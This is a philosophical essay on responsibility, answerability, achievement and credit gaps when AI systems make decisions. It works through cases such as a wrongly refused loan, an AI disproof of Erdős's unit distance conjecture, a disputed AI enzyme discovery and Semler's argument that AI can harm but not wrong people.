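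Some evidence supports the first of these worries. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, with very similar results in all three countries. Participants were willing to hold humans responsible for harm done by AI systems under their supervision. The results do not show whether the participants were right. A sceptic about responsibility gaps can say that ordinary people see no gap because there is none, while Danaher can say that they are blaming the wrong people, as he feared.

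A retribution gap can exist without a responsibility gap. If a careless manager dies before her trial, she was responsible, but nobody is left to punish. There may also be good reasons for a penalty other than desert. The philosopher Peter Königs points out that the law can impose sanctions to prevent future harm, and that this may satisfy much of the public's wish for justice.

### Blame, answerability and repair

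So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". A person is to blame for harm only if they were at fault, meaning they did something wrong without a justification or an excuse. But people who have been harmed usually also want an explanation from someone who owes them one (philosophers call this duty answerability), and they want somebody to put things right, for example by reversing the decision or paying compensation.

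Someone is accountable for a decision if they can be required to explain it, sanctioned for it or made to compensate for the harm. Laws and contracts can make people or organizations accountable even when they are not at fault. For example, a water company may have to pay for the damage from a burst main even if it had inspected the pipe the week before. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that many philosophers who write about accountability instead mean being a fit target of blame or praise.

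There can be a gap in one of these without a gap in the others. Da Silva gives the example of rules requiring AI systems to be explainable, which might ensure that everyone gets reasons but still leave nobody culpable. The gaps may also differ in importance. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) suggests that in some areas it might not be so bad if nobody were to blame, because the desire to blame may be something to overcome rather than satisfy. This is harder to say about the desire for an explanation.

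### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose Elena applies for a loan to open a bakery, and the bank's AI system turns her down, although she would have repaid it. She has spent two years out of work looking after her father, and the system has learned from past cases, without anyone writing a rule against carers, that people with long breaks in employment default more often.

The developer chose the data and decided what the system should predict. In testing, it found that the system would refuse one in twenty applicants who would have repaid, and it told the bank. The developer would be to blame if it had hidden this figure or never looked for it, but since it did neither, it is hard to fault.

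The bank knew the error rate when it bought the system, and it chose the score below which the system refuses an application. A lower cut-off would have approved Elena, along with some people who would have defaulted. The bank therefore decided how many people like Elena to turn away, and it profits from using the system. Whether it is to blame depends on whether that choice was reasonable and whether it gave people a way to appeal.

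The loan officer sees a score and the word "refuse" on her screen. She does not know about the employment break and cannot overrule the system. She might be to blame for being rude to Elena, but not for the refusal, although people in her position sometimes get blamed for systems they barely control.

The regulator let banks use such systems and asked only for an overall error rate. It could have asked for separate figures for carers. It would share the blame if it had ignored complaints about cases like Elena's, but hers may be the first such case.

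The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) observes that it is difficult to make a clear case against any one party or to divide the blame by percentages, although it is tempting to blame either the institution that uses a system or the developer. If all four took reasonable care, there may be no blame to divide. Even so, the bank can find out which facts counted against Elena, tell her, look at her application again and pay her costs.

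The reverse can also happen. Suppose the developer knew its system was unfair to carers, kept quiet and then went out of business, and nobody at the bank can work out why the system refused Elena. Someone is to blame, but nobody can give her an answer. Or the bank might accept the blame and explain everything, but go bankrupt before it can pay her.

### Many hands

Cases like Elena's are familiar from large organisations. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI is either this problem or another old one, the problem of whether a group can be responsible as a group.

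Llorca Albareda considers three views of what an AI system is. It might be a moral agent that is responsible for what it does, a moral agent that is not responsible, or not a moral agent at all. On the first view, he thinks we should understand the system as a responsible collective agent, as some philosophers understand companies. On the other two, any responsibility has to lie with the people who built and used the system, and the difficulty is that there are many of them. According to him, AI is distinctive because it gives people new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training, and because the systems are so numerous and widespread.

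A responsibility gap can also appear when only one person is involved. Suppose a woman builds a learning robot alone, tests it for a year and lets it mow her lawn, where it injures a neighbour in a way she could not have foreseen. She is the only contributor, so dividing up the contributions would not help. If nobody is to blame, it is because she took proper care. The number of people involved may therefore explain much of what is troubling about Elena's case, but it does not explain every gap.

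In 2025 the philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas argued that the responsibility gap exists but is neither new nor troubling. An example in Matthias's own paper supports the claim that it is not new. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, and the vehicle falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute delay in radio signals. The vehicle does not learn or make decisions, yet no one is responsible for the loss. Matthias says that society normally bears the cost of such accidents collectively, through taxes and insurance. If this is acceptable when older machines fail, it is hard to see why it should be unacceptable when AI systems do. Danaher has argued that some gaps are even welcome.

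*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots have created a new responsibility gap. When a person makes a promise or a statement, they commit themselves to the listener, who is then entitled to hold them to it. If a chatbot tells Elena that her loan is safe, its words would normally carry such a commitment, but perhaps nobody has made one. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian does not create this problem, because the pedestrian was not relying on anyone's word.

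Spreading the cost of accidents addresses the worry about the responsibility gap only if victims actually receive compensation. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* notes that many ethicists reject the idea that such harms are mere misfortunes, because it seems to imply that victims have no moral right to compensation. This may not follow, since the owner of a burst water main may owe compensation without being at fault. But someone has to make the rule that requires the owner to pay, and if no one has made such a rule for loans, the comparison with older machines doesn't help Elena.

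### Other descriptions of the problem

Some philosophers, including Kasar (2025), agree that AI makes responsibility harder to deal with but think "gap" is the wrong word for the difficulty. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and argues that there is an abundance of responsibility, with too many people responsible for what an AI system does rather than too few. On this view, the trouble in Elena's case is that the developer, the bank and the regulator can each say that the other two are responsible.

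This fits the case well, but there could still be a responsibility gap. On Da Silva's definition, a gap exists when people bear less responsibility than the case seems to demand, even if several people bear some. If three organisations each made a small and nearly excusable error, and together they ruined hundreds of small businesses, all three would bear some responsibility, but the total might still be too little for the harm done.

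*Find the Gap* attributes the problem to a lack of what it calls vulnerability. Holding people responsible works because they can feel shame or guilt, lose their reputation or have to face the person they hurt. An AI system has none of these vulnerabilities. In a large organisation, the people around the system often lack them too, because their jobs keep them away from anyone it might harm. The engineers who built the credit model will never meet Elena or hear of her. One advantage of this account is that its remedy does not require any theory of control. The bank could put someone in a position where Elena's complaint reaches and affects them. The account is less helpful about who that person should be, or whether they would deserve it.

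### What blame is for

We can also judge how much the gap matters by asking what would be lost if nobody were to blame. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) collects philosophers' main accounts of what blame is for. Daniel Dennett thinks the threat of punishment keeps most people from doing wrong. Others think resentment and gratitude teach people to notice moral reasons, much as a child learns from a parent's reactions. Miranda Fricker says blame aims to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, so that he comes to see what he did as his victim sees it. On other views, blame is a protest, or a way of adjusting a damaged relationship, as when a friend lies to you and you may trust her less until she apologises.

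Gogoshin accepts that AI systems cannot be responsible and that responsibility gaps therefore arise, but argues that AI does not threaten any of the goods worth keeping. The most important of these are that people learn to behave responsibly, which reduces harm, and that they take responsibility for their actions. A bank's use of AI, for example, will not stop friends from forgiving each other. Gogoshin also thinks that the practice of blame is badly flawed, citing evidence that it does harm, and rejects the idea that punishing wrongdoers is good in itself. Gogoshin thinks it matters more how moral decisions are made and which people and agendas are behind the AI systems.

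The argument is convincing about blame in general, but less so about blame in organisations that use AI. If managers learn that nobody gets blamed for a refusal when software makes it, they have less reason to check the software, and an unscrupulous bank might adopt it to avoid blame. The deterrent effect that Dennett describes would then be weaker where the decisions are made. Gogoshin could reply that fines and inspections can deter banks even if nobody deserves blame, and that seems right about deterrence. But Elena may also want to protest to someone who can see that she has a point, and a fine two years later does not give her that opportunity.

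### Taking responsibility

If nobody is responsible for an AI system's mistakes, perhaps someone could agree to take responsibility for them. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior military commander should accept, in advance, the blame and punishment for anything that autonomous weapons do under her command. They compared this to a blank cheque. Accepting this responsibility would be a condition of the post, much as a lecturer accepts the duty to teach when taking a job.

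Kiener objects that nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to take the blame. If the commander was careful and had good reason to use the weapon, she is not at fault, and blaming her would be a mistake whatever she has signed. If she was at fault, she is to blame whether or not she signed anything.

However, Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable. Someone who helped to build or use an AI system can declare that she will answer for the harm it did, even after it has happened. She then owes the victim an explanation, and perhaps also an apology and steps to prevent a repetition. Kiener compares this to promising. On one account, promises bind because people have an interest in having a say over what others owe them. Victims have a similar interest. They want someone to owe them an explanation, because otherwise their injury is treated like bad luck or damage to an object,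 and they want to be able to insist on the explanation or waive it. The bank's head of lending could satisfy this interest, because he was closely involved in Elena's refusal and his part in it mattered. A stranger could not, and Elena might well feel insulted if a baker in another town declared herself answerable for it.

The obvious weakness is that nobody may come forward. Kiener answers that institutions can make answerability a condition of certain jobs, and that this is fairer than making blame a condition because explaining and apologising are much lighter burdens than punishment. He also thinks that when the harm is serious and nobody else can meaningfully take responsibility, a person may have a duty to do so. But if the head of lending has a duty to make himself answerable to Elena, he may already have had a duty to her before he spoke. His answerability seems to come mostly from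 his involvement, which his declaration may only acknowledge.

### Assigning responsibility

Other proposals do not depend on volunteers. *Instrumental Robots* recommends treating AI systems as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the bank refused Elena, using software as its tool. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, suggests a rule for cases in which nobody seems to be responsible. Under this rule, responsibility should go primarily to people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that caused the present lack of control, and who expected to benefit personally.

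Under the rule, responsibility in Elena's case falls on the people at the bank who replaced the loan officers' judgement with the AI system and expected to gain from the savings, and on the developer's owners, who built the system to make money. The loan officer, who had no say, and the regulator, whose staff gained nothing, are not responsible. Most people would probably find this fair.

Gong claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions, but this is doubtful. A charity might install Matthias's cancer program in a remote clinic without anyone there expecting a personal benefit. An officer may deploy an autonomous weapon to protect her soldiers and gain nothing herself. The benefit condition also seems better suited to deciding who should pay than who is to blame. It is fair for a bank that profits from a risky system to bear the resulting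 losses, even though making a profit is not a fault.

Sometimes there may be nobody to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent may keep operating after its owner has died, or its owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies. The paper proposes ways to hold the agent itself, or an entity connected with it, accountable. This could help repair the harm, for instance if the agent had to keep money in an account from which courts could compensate its victims. But it would not give the victims anyone to blame.

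### Whether a responsibility gap makes a decision worth less

These proposals are about what to do when nobody is responsible. Someone who ranks AI decisions lower because nobody is responsible for them also has to show that this makes a decision worth less. That is hard to reconcile with Semler's claim that AI outputs are mere behaviour, like the wind. When a storm destroys a house, nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a gap, which Da Silva discusses, therefore requires that the harm come from something that is at least a minimal agent, and that a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. If AI systems are no more agents than the wind is, they do not create gaps in this sense. Elena's refusal would then differ from a storm in that people chose to use the system, which is a reason to ask about their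 responsibility.

Committees are a better test, because they can create a gap without any machine. Da Silva discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three members of an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut everyone's pay to fund a safety measure. They will do it only if a majority agrees on each of three questions, and they vote as follows:

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the pay cut bearable? | Would this member cut pay? |
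|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each question gets a two-to-one majority, so the firm cuts pay, although all three members think it should not. An employee who feels wronged can find nobody who favoured the cut. It would be strange to infer that the decision has less moral value than the same decision by a single owner.

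It is very hard to design a committee that avoids such problems. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about cases of this type. Any procedure that avoids both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation" (roughly, different people being responsible for different features of the outcome) is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision. Anyone who thinks that gaps make decisions worth less must then say that a dictator's decisions are better than a committee's in at least this respect. They could accept this and add that fairness matters more, but then they should be equally ready to let accuracy or speed outweigh the gap when an AI system decides.

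Companies raise the same issue with higher stakes. In March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive what might have seemed a fitting penalty. One natural response is that the company should have been punished, or that the law should require a named director to answer for safety. It would be odd to conclude instead that companies' decisions are worth less than individuals' decisions. Matthias himself now seems to see the problem this way. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

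The comparison is limited, because companies consist of people who can feel guilty and change their ways, and an AI system does not. But the bank that uses the system consists of people too. Suppose two banks use the same system and refuse the same applicants. One has appointed a director who must answer for every refusal, and has set money aside to compensate people it wrongly turned down. The other makes applicants sign away any right to complain. The first bank's arrangement is clearly better. If the problem with AI decisions is that nobody is answerable for them, the first bank has solved it, and its refusals are no worse in this respect than those of a bank where managers answer for their staff.

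If Kiener is right that blame requires fault, nobody is to blame when everyone has been careful and the system still gets it wrong, even if a contract appoints someone to take responsibility. But people make blameless mistakes too. Camilla's assistant manager might study both files conscientiously and still dismiss the wrong person, and his colleagues would have no more reason to blame him than to blame the makers of a well-tested system. If people and the system are equally accurate, human decisions leave someone to blame more often only if more of the human mistakes are somebody's fault, and it is hard to see why that would count in their favour.

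Difficulty in assigning blame for harm is also no reason to rank most AI decisions lower, because blame for harm doesn't arise when the decision was right. Answerability still matters in those cases, since someone who was rightly refused a loan may want to know why. A bank that cannot tell her has a reason not to use the system until it can.

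## Credit for good results produced by AI

When a decision turns out well, people may ask who deserves the credit. If Camilla's AI system picks the right employee, perhaps nobody deserves it. Camilla only followed the system's choice, and its developers may never have heard of her company. Someone might conclude that a good result from an AI system is worth less than the same result from a person, because no person achieved it.

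### Achievement gaps

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, lost a match 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He retired in 2019, saying he would no longer be at the top even if he became number one. Danaher and Nyholm (2020) begin *Automation, work and the achievement gap* with his story. They argue that automation can produce valuable results while taking away people's chance to achieve them. They call this an achievement gap and describe it as the inverse of a responsibility gap, since the outcome is good but nobody has earned the praise.

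On their account, how much someone has achieved depends on four things. The first is the value of the result. The second is whether the person brought it about without too much luck. A lottery winner bought the ticket, but she did not achieve her wealth. The third is how much effort, time or stress it took. A professional may find a marathon easier than an amateur does, but her long hours of training also count. The fourth is whether the person acted voluntarily. A donor who gives away his fortune at gunpoint deserves less credit than one who does so by choice.

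Neither effort nor voluntariness is strictly necessary for an achievement. Even if Mozart could write an opera with little effort, it was still a great achievement. Skill is not listed as a separate factor, but it matters indirectly because skilled people rely less on luck and have usually practised for years.

A worker whose job goes entirely to a machine can no longer achieve anything in that job. Danaher and Nyholm focus more on people who keep their jobs but work alongside machines. Those who maintain the machines are like a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but do not perform. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm may work hard, but she no longer plans anything. Even AlphaGo's designers have a weak claim to credit for its winning moves, because those moves surprised them. Camilla's claim to credit for her system's choice is weaker still, since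 she did not build the system.

Other philosophers doubt that this is a serious problem. Tigard's 2021 reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, argues that the idea of a gap rests on conceptual ambiguities. Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak claim that some gaps may appear from the strong claim that people will have fewer chances to achieve things overall. The strong claim is much harder to establish, because automation also creates new things to achieve, such as building AlphaGo. In FAU's *Beyond Responsibility* (2026), the programme of a workshop in Erlangen, Daniela Vacek proposes crediting the people involved, collectively or vicariously. She rejects crediting the AI system itself.

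All of this concerns what people lose. To rank the AI system's result lower, someone would also have to show that the missing achievement makes the result worse. Danaher and Nyholm's own account gives a reason to doubt that it does. They say that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way can itself be an achievement. If Camilla's company banned its AI system only so that managers could take credit for their choices, it would be making the task arbitrarily harder.

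### Authorless works

The question of credit also arises for texts and pictures, where credit normally goes to the author. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image with the US Copyright Office and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. In *Big Tech is wrong*, Moruzzi argues against such claims on the grounds that authorship requires agency, responsibility and expression, and that today's AI systems lack them.

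If the program is not the author, perhaps nobody is. Philosophers often define artifacts as intentional products of human activity, which suggests that they all have authors. Irmak (2024) argues in *Artifacts Without Authors* that generative AI has produced some that do not. At the Erlangen workshop, Nyholm set out this view alongside four others: that a language model can be an author, that it can be a co-author, that the person using it is always the author, and that the person is only ever a co-author.

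Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a sonnet about the sea and hands in the first one it produces. It would be odd to call her the author, since she would have contributed just as much by asking a friend to write it. If she spends a month rewriting the sonnet with the chatbot's help, she has a much better claim to authorship. "Authorless" therefore seems to fit only some AI texts.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that some philosophers deny that a model can be an author because it only seems to meet the conditions, but then propose making it a co-author, a role that people also normally reserve for humans. Cal Poly's *AI-Assisted Authorship* (2023) suggests a more practical test, based on how much of the AI system's contribution survives in the final product and whether a human author would normally get credit for such a product. This may be a good rule for deciding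 when to name the system, but naming it only tells readers where the text came from and doesn't imply that the system deserves praise.

Klenk also describes an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that AI affects credit and blame unequally. Someone who writes with AI help can be blamed if the text is bad, but does not deserve equal praise if it is good. If they are right, Camilla has a selfish reason to make the choice herself, but the credit she would gain does not make the choice any better for the employee who keeps her job. Similarly, a leaflet explaining how to use an inhaler is just as helpful to a patient even if nobody deserves praise for writing it.

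A memoir about grief, like an original painting, is valuable partly because of who made it, and readers would feel cheated if they learned a program had written it.

### The unit distance problem

A mathematical proof is more like the leaflet, because its correctness does not depend on who found it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* such pairs, where *c* is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best arrangements does so in the same way.

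In May 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements of more and more points whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The fixed amount in their version is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive amount is enough to disprove the conjecture.

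Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The natural way to generalise it is to pick a richer number system and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this gives only Erdős's old bound, whichever system one picks, so mathematicians had no reason to think changing the system would help. The model instead used increasingly complex systems as the number of points grew.

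The disproof is as correct as it would be if a person had found it. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. If it lacks something that a human's disproof would have, the difference must therefore be in how the model found it or in what people learned from it.

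Judged by Danaher and Nyholm's four factors, the model's performance is mixed. The result was valuable, and Erdős had once offered $500 for it. It was probably not just luck either. Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, reports that it went through many ideas quickly but worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. The model may do less well on effort, which Danaher and Nyholm describe as overcoming the wish to give up. Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample himself and failed, suggests that AI systems have an edge because they can explore treacherous ground for longer "without getting overwhelmed". If so, the same advantage makes the model's success less of an achievement, because it had less to overcome. The model also did not choose the problem.

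A person who had found the construction would have deserved admiration for doubting what most experts believed and persisting with an approach that looked hopeless. No one did this, which is a loss if such feats are valuable. But people still achieved things connected with the disproof. OpenAI's researchers built the model, earlier mathematicians developed the number theory the proof relies on, and Sawin saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used several.

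Impressive performance can come without understanding. Thomas Bloom, who also commented on the proof, asks whether any AI proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and for this one his answer is "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several experts thought that a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer. But the conjecture is false, so no one could have proved it, and a human who found the same counterexample would have disappointed them in the same way.

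One difference is that a person who finds a proof usually understands it and can explain it to others, whereas the nine mathematicians had to work through the model's text. Without that work, mathematicians might have known that Erdős was wrong but not why. An AI proof may therefore be worth less until someone understands it, but so may a human proof that only its author can follow.

### A disputed enzyme

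Gowers says the model solved the unit distance problem without human intervention once it had been given the task. It is less clear who deserves credit for a discovery in biology. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that its AI model, Claude, had "autonomously discovered" a group of enzymes associated with repeated stretches of DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind gene editing. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) reported that about 950 AI agents had searched a huge DNA database and that nobody yet knew what the enzymes do.

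Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had studied the enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, questioned this account. He told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The team had shared that work with Claude while using it for research. The Irish Times (2026) said in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that this cast doubt on the claim that the AI had made the breakthrough independently. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

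Anthropic's scientists deserve much of the credit if they told the agents which enzymes to look at, just as engineers do for a car that they design and robots build. If the agents somehow drew on the Copenhagen team's findings, that team deserves a large share. If neither happened, the agents independently found what human biologists had already found. Even then, they had help. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists do all of its lab work.

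The enzymes are the same in every version of the story, and any medicine based on them would work equally well, but the versions differ in whether someone has been treated unfairly. Mestre's team had worked on the enzymes for four years, so losing the credit would harm them. AI makes such disputes harder to settle. In a comment that Alon and colleagues published, Melanie Matchett Wood notes that when human mathematicians do not cite closely related work, their colleagues assume that they did not know about it. Colleagues cannot assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work.

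### From works to moral decisions

Suppose a child falls into a river. In one case, a passer-by who swims badly jumps in and pulls her out. In another, a rescue drone drops a float and tows her to the bank. The child's life is worth the same in both cases. People would be right to praise the passer-by for his bravery. In the second case, the drone's designers may deserve thanks for their skill, but nobody was brave, so nobody deserves praise for courage.

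The passer-by's courage does not make his rescue the better one to choose. His courage is admirable when the child needs him, but if he can see that the drone is about to reach her and is just as likely to save her, jumping in would be reckless. Someone who can send either of them should send the drone, because that spares him the danger that would have made his rescue brave. People can regret that there are fewer heroic rescues without wanting more people to risk drowning.

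Most moral decisions do not take much courage. If Camilla's assistant reads two files and picks the right employee, his colleagues will probably not consider it a great achievement. If achievement made human decisions worth more than AI decisions, his choice would hardly outrank the software's. On that view, a choice he agonised over would also be worth more than one he found easy, even if he found it easy because he was fair-minded.

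The point about understanding applies better to Camilla's case. If the AI system gives her only a name, she doesn't learn why that employee should go. But Semler stipulates that the system can give good reasons, and Camilla can learn from those much as the mathematicians learned from the model's proof.

Sometimes the value of what a person does for someone depends partly on the trouble they took. If a friend gives up her evening to visit you in hospital, you value the visit partly because she made that effort. A chatbot might be better company, but sending it instead would not be the same kindness. Similarly, an apology means little unless it comes from the person who did the harm. But if Elena's bank had approved her loan, she could have opened her bakery whether or not anyone there deserved credit for the decision.

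## Being wronged and being merely harmed

Credit matters mostly to the people who make decisions. Those affected by a decision may care more about what they can demand when it goes wrong. One of Semler's objections to letting AI decide cases like Camilla's starts with the people affected.

Doing wrong is different from wronging someone. In an example from *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker 2017), someone promises to help Stephanie move house and then stays at home. He does wrong, and he also wrongs Stephanie in particular, because he owed her the help. According to *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims* (Slavny 2025), the victim of such a wrong can usually demand an explanation, an apology and compensation.

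Semler's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To wrong a person is to breach a duty owed to that person.
2. Only moral agents have duties.
3. AI systems are not moral agents, so they can harm people but cannot wrong them.
4. The victim of a wrong has claims that the victim of mere harm lacks.
5. So replacing a person's decision with an AI system's output removes those claims.
6. Where someone's rights are at stake, removing those claims fails to respect the rights.

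People sometimes say that a machine did the wrong thing. If they say this about a robot vacuum cleaner that bumped into a child, they may mean that it malfunctioned, that the result was bad, or that a person who did the same would have acted wrongly. None of these meanings implies that the vacuum cleaner owed the child anything.

To support the fourth step, Semler imagines a man called Marcel who falls and breaks his arm. If the wind knocked him over, he has no one to demand an apology from. If an angry passer-by pushed him, he can demand an apology, compensation and an acknowledgement that he was mistreated. Semler calls these claims a "moral toolkit".

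### Fabiana's complaint

In Semler's example, Fabiana, the employee who loses her job, thinks the company should have dismissed her colleague instead. If the assistant manager chose her for dismissal, she can ask whether he failed in a duty to her, for instance by favouring a friend, but she cannot ask this about the AI system if it made the choice. Semler says that she then has no complaint in the first place, so giving her someone to complain to would not help.

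If the company had gone bankrupt and everyone had lost their jobs, Fabiana would have suffered the same harm, but nobody would have violated her rights. Semler thinks Camilla's use of the AI system is worse than a bankruptcy. Fabiana may have a right to a fair decision. Camilla turns the decision into mere behaviour, so nobody can violate or respect that right, and a right that nobody could ever violate would be of no use to Fabiana.

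### The bad-luck view

In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) finds it unsatisfying to treat harm by self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as merely bad luck. People have rights against being harmed, and Eggert holds that those rights should not stop mattering when someone hands the decision to a machine. The bad-luck view may seem to follow if AI systems cannot wrong people. It puts a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in the same moral position as someone struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. Unlike a lightning strike, the violation of a right normally creates a claim to compensation, and sometimes makes the violator liable to punishment.

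Eggert also considers the philosopher Judith Thomson's view that something can violate a right without being a moral agent, which would mean that a car could violate the pedestrian's rights. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger is not subject to moral constraints and so cannot violate a right. Eggert then considers the view that engineers could program machines to behave as though they had duties. She replies that complying with a duty involves knowing that one is bound by it, and such a machine would not know this.

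Eggert and Semler both reject the bad-luck view, but for different purposes. Semler accepts that the AI system's part in Fabiana's dismissal is like the wind's, and treats this as a reason not to use the system. Eggert thinks that in many cases the victims' rights have been violated, and that moral theory has to explain how. If she is right, Semler's fifth step is doubtful, because the victims keep their claims.

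Eggert argues that a driver may save her own life rather than sacrifice it for five strangers, but a government must value all its citizens' lives equally. The government may therefore have to forbid her car to protect her in a case where she could permissibly have protected herself. Eggert also argues that autonomous weapons should follow stricter rules than soldiers do, because soldiers who kill innocent people may have an excuse, such as duress or poor information, and a weapon cannot. This second argument is weaker because an excuse reduces blame for an impermissible act. It does not show that soldiers may do things that weapons may not.

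Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Eggert argues that if this is wrong partly because of the pusher's attitude, a robot that pushed him might do nothing impermissible, and people could make a forbidden killing acceptable by delegating it to a robot. She suggests avoiding this by starting from the potential victims' rights, for example with the rule that a weapon must never kill civilians.

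### Whether it is better not to be wronged

Fabiana loses her job either way, so she might prefer not to have been mistreated as well. Slavny says he would rather have his arm broken by an innocent accident than by a botched attempt to kill the person next to him. Marcel might likewise prefer to have been harmed by the wind rather than by the passer-by.

Semler answers by extending her comparison with promising to cover rights. People accept the risk of a broken promise because promises are worth having and because they can make demands if someone breaks one. She makes a similar point about relationships, which people value even though they can end in heartbreak.

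The comparison shows that risking a wrong can be worthwhile, but the benefit is clearer with promises. If someone promises Stephanie help on Saturday, she can hire a van for that day. When the assistant manager treats Fabiana fairly, it is less obvious what she gains over an equally fair result from the software. Semler would say that the assistant manager has respected her right, but this assumes that a company cannot respect her right by using software.

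Even if victims benefit from having someone to hold to account, that benefit has limits. Eggert agrees that, other things being equal, a world in which people can put wrongs right is better than one in which they cannot. But she thinks it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more harm so that victims have firmer claims, since those claims matter only because people's rights do. This objection does not apply to Semler's argument as long as the person and the AI system are equally accurate.

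### Where the wrong lies

Fabiana may also seem to have a complaint against Camilla. Eggert suggests a basis for it. She thinks people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing, which is why no decent society would appoint psychopaths as judges.

Semler replies that this wrong doesn't match Fabiana's grievance, which is that she lost her job by mistake. If Camilla wronged her by using the AI system, the wrong was subjecting her to an algorithm's decision, and Fabiana could complain of that even if the decision had been correct. Semler would hold Camilla responsible for delegating the decision, but not for dismissing Fabiana.

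This is a good reply to someone who objects only to Camilla's method. But people can also wrong others through things that have no duties. If a film crew points a giant fan at Marcel and it knocks him over, the crew has wronged him, even though the fan has not. It would be odd to tell him that he can complain only about their use of a fan, and not about being knocked over. Semler herself writes of Camilla making Fabiana redundant "through AI". If that is what Camilla did, Fabiana can complain to her about losing the job.

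Negligence has the same structure. In one of Slavny's examples, Ali sets off an explosion in an unfenced quarry that hikers often cross, injuring a hiker named Bea. Ali's fault was failing to put up a fence, but the wrong he did to Bea was injuring her. In another version, Bea escapes and an unforeseeable storm blows a paraglider, Cat, into the quarry. Slavny argues that Ali wrongs Cat too, because his carelessness towards the hikers caused Cat's injury. It would be strange for Ali to tell Cat that he felt guilty only about the hikers. But if hikers never came near the quarry, Ali would have had no reason to build a fence, and Cat's injury would be an innocent accident.

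Suppose Camilla had ignored warnings that the AI system misread the files of part-time staff. If that fault made it misread Fabiana's file, Camilla would have wronged her by causing her to lose her job. On Slavny's view, Camilla could have wronged her even if Fabiana worked full time and nobody could have foreseen that the fault would affect her. If Camilla had taken every reasonable precaution, Fabiana would have no complaint of negligence against her, just as she would have none against a careful assistant manager.

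### Duties an employer cannot pass on

Employers also answer for wrongs their staff commit at work, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If a nurse carelessly gives a patient ten times the right dose, the hospital normally has to pay, however well it trained her. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm done by AI. Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded an AI system cannot owe duties, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. If software sets the dose, there is no careless nurse for the hospital to answer for. This is very close to Semler's argument.

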